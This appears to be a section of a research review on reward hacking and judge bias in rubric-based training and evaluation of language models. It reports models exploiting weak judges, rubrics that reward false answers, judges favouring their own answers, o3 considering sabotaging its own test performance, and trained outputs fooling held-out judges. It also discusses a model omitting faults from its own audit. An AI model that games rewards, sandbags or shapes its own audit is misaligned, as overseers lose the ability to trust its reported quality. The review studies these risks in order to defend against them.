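One way to check for reward hacking is to measure the improvement with a different judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to follow complicated instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash applying expert-written criteria. On 81 prompts not used in training, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. With GPT-5.4-mini as judge, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

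The gain was about 40% smaller when another judge replaced Gemini in the second test, but the change of judge probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The trained and untrained models wrote new answers for that test, so the answers changed along with the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had also saved ten versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored best on these same 81 prompts. The top score among ten versions is usually raised a little by luck, so the gain would probably have shrunk on new answers even if Gemini had graded them. To measure the effect of changing the judge, both judges have to grade the same stored answers.

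In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used model-written rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some training runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

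The share could rise even if the model weren't learning to exploit the judge, because an inconsistent judge gives some wrong credits at random, and these make up more of the total once real improvements become rare. The scores on HealthBench, whose criteria weren't used in the training, are clearer evidence of harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

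Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria could prevent many of these errors. In other cases, the judge credited the answer with a claim it didn't make, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

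### When the judge is right and the rubric is not

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

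The likely reason is that criteria for what an answer should contain are easier to write than criteria for everything that could go wrong with it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the other criteria than before. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

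No people took part in this comparison, and the judges may simply dislike long answers, since conciseness fell the most. Retraining the model with more weight on errors would test the explanation. Criteria written by experts have the same problem. In HealthBench, physicians put 76% of the weight on presence criteria, and the panel's preference again depended on whether it had the rubric. A higher HealthBench score is therefore good evidence against mistakes by one training judge, but weaker evidence that the answers are better overall.

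### Criteria that reward a false answer

Some rubrics reward false answers outright. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. In one, the user wants a single, unhedged probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer explains that they don't provide one.

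Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gives full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", treating the lack of trials as proof of no effect. Claude Opus then read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. That answer, 0.0%, scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Sonnet had accepted the premise of an unreasonable request when it wrote the rubric, as happened in the RubricBench examples of Zhang and colleagues.

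Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a false answer scored at least as well as the honest one. They compared rubrics written by eleven models. Across 150 tasks, the share exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%. The reductions for two other models were smaller and less certain.

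These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is false. For one set of 45 rubrics, with the answers and scores unchanged, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 deciding, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rubrics based on the researchers' own list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited, but that list also defined what counted as false, so the result is close to guaranteed. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that some rubrics would reward a model for giving false answers, but not how quickly a model in training would learn to give them.

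### Judges that favour their own answers

If the model under test also acts as the judge, its verdicts may be biased even when someone else wrote the criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on the statistics of measuring this bias, points out that a judge may give its own answers high scores because they are better, so the bias is hard to isolate in studies that have no independent measure of quality.

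Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a given test. Twelve models answered the prompts and judged all the answers, one criterion at a time. For each judge, the researchers calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of failed criteria the judge passes in its own answers) / (the same share in unrelated models' answers).

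If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 8% of those that unrelated models' answers fail, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1.

On the instruction-following test IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The effect was larger for code, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the code criteria, so that ratio compares rare errors. Misunderstanding, rather than favouritism, could also produce a high ratio. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code and may then approve it for the same reason. The ratio stayed high when the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to judge, but that comparison can't rule out errors specific to one model.

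No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for that judge's general strictness. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B gave itself nearly 11. Not every judge showed this bias, as five of the twelve had self-preference ratios below 1. The bias was stronger for criteria that deduct points for a fault than for criteria that award points. It increased even more when criteria concerned communication, global health or emergency referrals rather than accuracy.

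Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether a rubric affects judges' bias toward their own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Judges using a rubric placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.26 when they ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without one. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

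Ansari and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that rubric design is not an effective tool against self-preference. Their rubric consisted of five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and judges didn't have to follow their rubric scores when ranking answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two positions higher than those judges did. Pombal and colleagues found much less bias when judges checked separate criteria than when they compared two answers side by side, so a rubric may help if the judge's verdicts on its criteria determine the result. In the medical study, physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know which judges' rankings were closer to expert opinion.

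### When a model writes the criteria for its own audit

A frontier model may be the most capable author available, and its developer may want it to write the criteria for its own audit. The model could then omit an important fault, either because it does not recognise it as a fault or deliberately, in order to pass.

Blind spots are the better documented risk. As an earlier section described, Skalnes and colleagues found that editing answers to meet model-written criteria barely improved them by physicians' standards. Asgari and colleagues found that models that revised criteria without labels drifted towards their own standards. But neither study had a model write criteria for its own answers. The closest test of such a conflict of interest involved test questions instead of criteria.

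In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English. The table shows how many positions higher a model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests. The maximum is two.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
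|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model had both roles, it always ranked itself first. Even when an independent program scored the translations, each model did somewhat better on its own texts. The models had not been told to favour themselves, but their texts tended to repeat patterns they could translate well. More varied texts reduced the bias. A model that writes criteria might similarly list the qualities it already pays attention to when it answers. To test this, each model could write criteria for the same prompts, and one outside judge could apply every list to every model's answers.

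Researchers don't seem to have tested whether models that write criteria deliberately leave some out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes reasoning by OpenAI's o3, from tests designed to elicit deception, in which the model suspects a test and considers sabotaging its own performance. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that three judges became 2 to 4 percentage points more lenient on average when their prompts mentioned the consequences of a verdict, and that their written reasoning gave no sign of this. Neither finding shows that a model would leave a criterion out of its own audit, but the second suggests that reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the omission.

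An experiment could start by training a known fault into a model and confirming that the model can describe it. The model would then write audit criteria under two conditions. In one, it would believe that the audit is of itself, and in the other, that the audit is of an unrelated model with the same fault. If the criterion for that fault is missing in both conditions, the model probably didn't think of it. If it is missing only when the model believes it is being audited itself, the omission is self-serving.

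Developers already let models help with their own evaluation. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. In the model's system card, quoted in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the results this way, though it found no evidence of dangerous behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) objects that the later model's evaluators came mostly from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

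### Which safeguards help?

A single model that writes the criteria, applies them and trains on the result has nothing to correct its mistakes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues therefore call for reference points from outside the model. Developers can get these from other criteria writers, other judges, criteria not used in training, or people.

A second author can add criteria that the first one missed, but only if their blind spots differ. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the rubrics of three GPT-5.6 models were exploited on 19, 19 and 23 of the 45 hard tasks. If these failures had been independent, at least one rubric would have been exploited on about 38 tasks. The actual number was 27, so all three must have been exploited on at least seven of the same tasks. Some of the overlap must come from tasks that are hard for everyone, and authors from different companies might overlap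 less. Merging lists also brings in every author's mistaken criteria along with the useful ones.

**A judge from another family** removes a model's preference for its own answers, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Changing the judge also doesn't fix flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies, which still favoured the trained model as long as the judges used the rubric. Outside judges should therefore also grade some answers without it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes such a check on a system for finding documents. Two judges from different families saw a reference answer but no rubric, and their scores ranked the trained versions in the same order as the measures of search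 quality did.

A model trained to satisfy one judge can learn to write answers that fool another, even a stronger outside judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which training with reasoning models as judges produced answers that also deceived the judge held back for the final evaluation. As an earlier section showed, judges from different model families can also share errors.

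**Criteria withheld from training.** In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table shows the model's scores on different questions and criteria, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge.

| Criteria left out at each step | Best score during training | Average late in training |
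|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving criteria out reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have given 67.5%, better than any of the late averages. That point is hard to recognise because GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal of it in the trained model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. It measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric lacks.

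For an audit, some criteria should be permanently kept out of training, and they should differ in content from the criteria used in training. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is left out independently with 50% probability, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Withheld criteria written by the same author may still reflect that author's blind spots.

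People who label a sample of answers can notice a fault that no criterion covers, if they judge each answer as a whole and don't just apply the list. In the security task, 36 labelled reports were enough to teach Opus that advice was optional. But a sample that small can easily miss rare faults.

Labels can also correct the overall result for a judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's quality. In the simplest case, let *q* be the share of outputs that the judge passes, *t* the share of good outputs it passes and *f* the share of bad outputs it passes. Then

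share of good outputs = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Suppose that before a model is trained on the criteria, a judge passes 90% of its good outputs, 10% of its bad ones and 70% of all its outputs. The share of good outputs is then (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 75%. After training, the judge passes 75% of all outputs. Using the old error rates, we would estimate that (0.75 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 81% are good. But if the model has learned to write bad outputs that the judge passes 40% of the time, the true share is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 70%. Detecting this drop in quality, despite the higher pass rate, requires labels on the trained model's own outputs.
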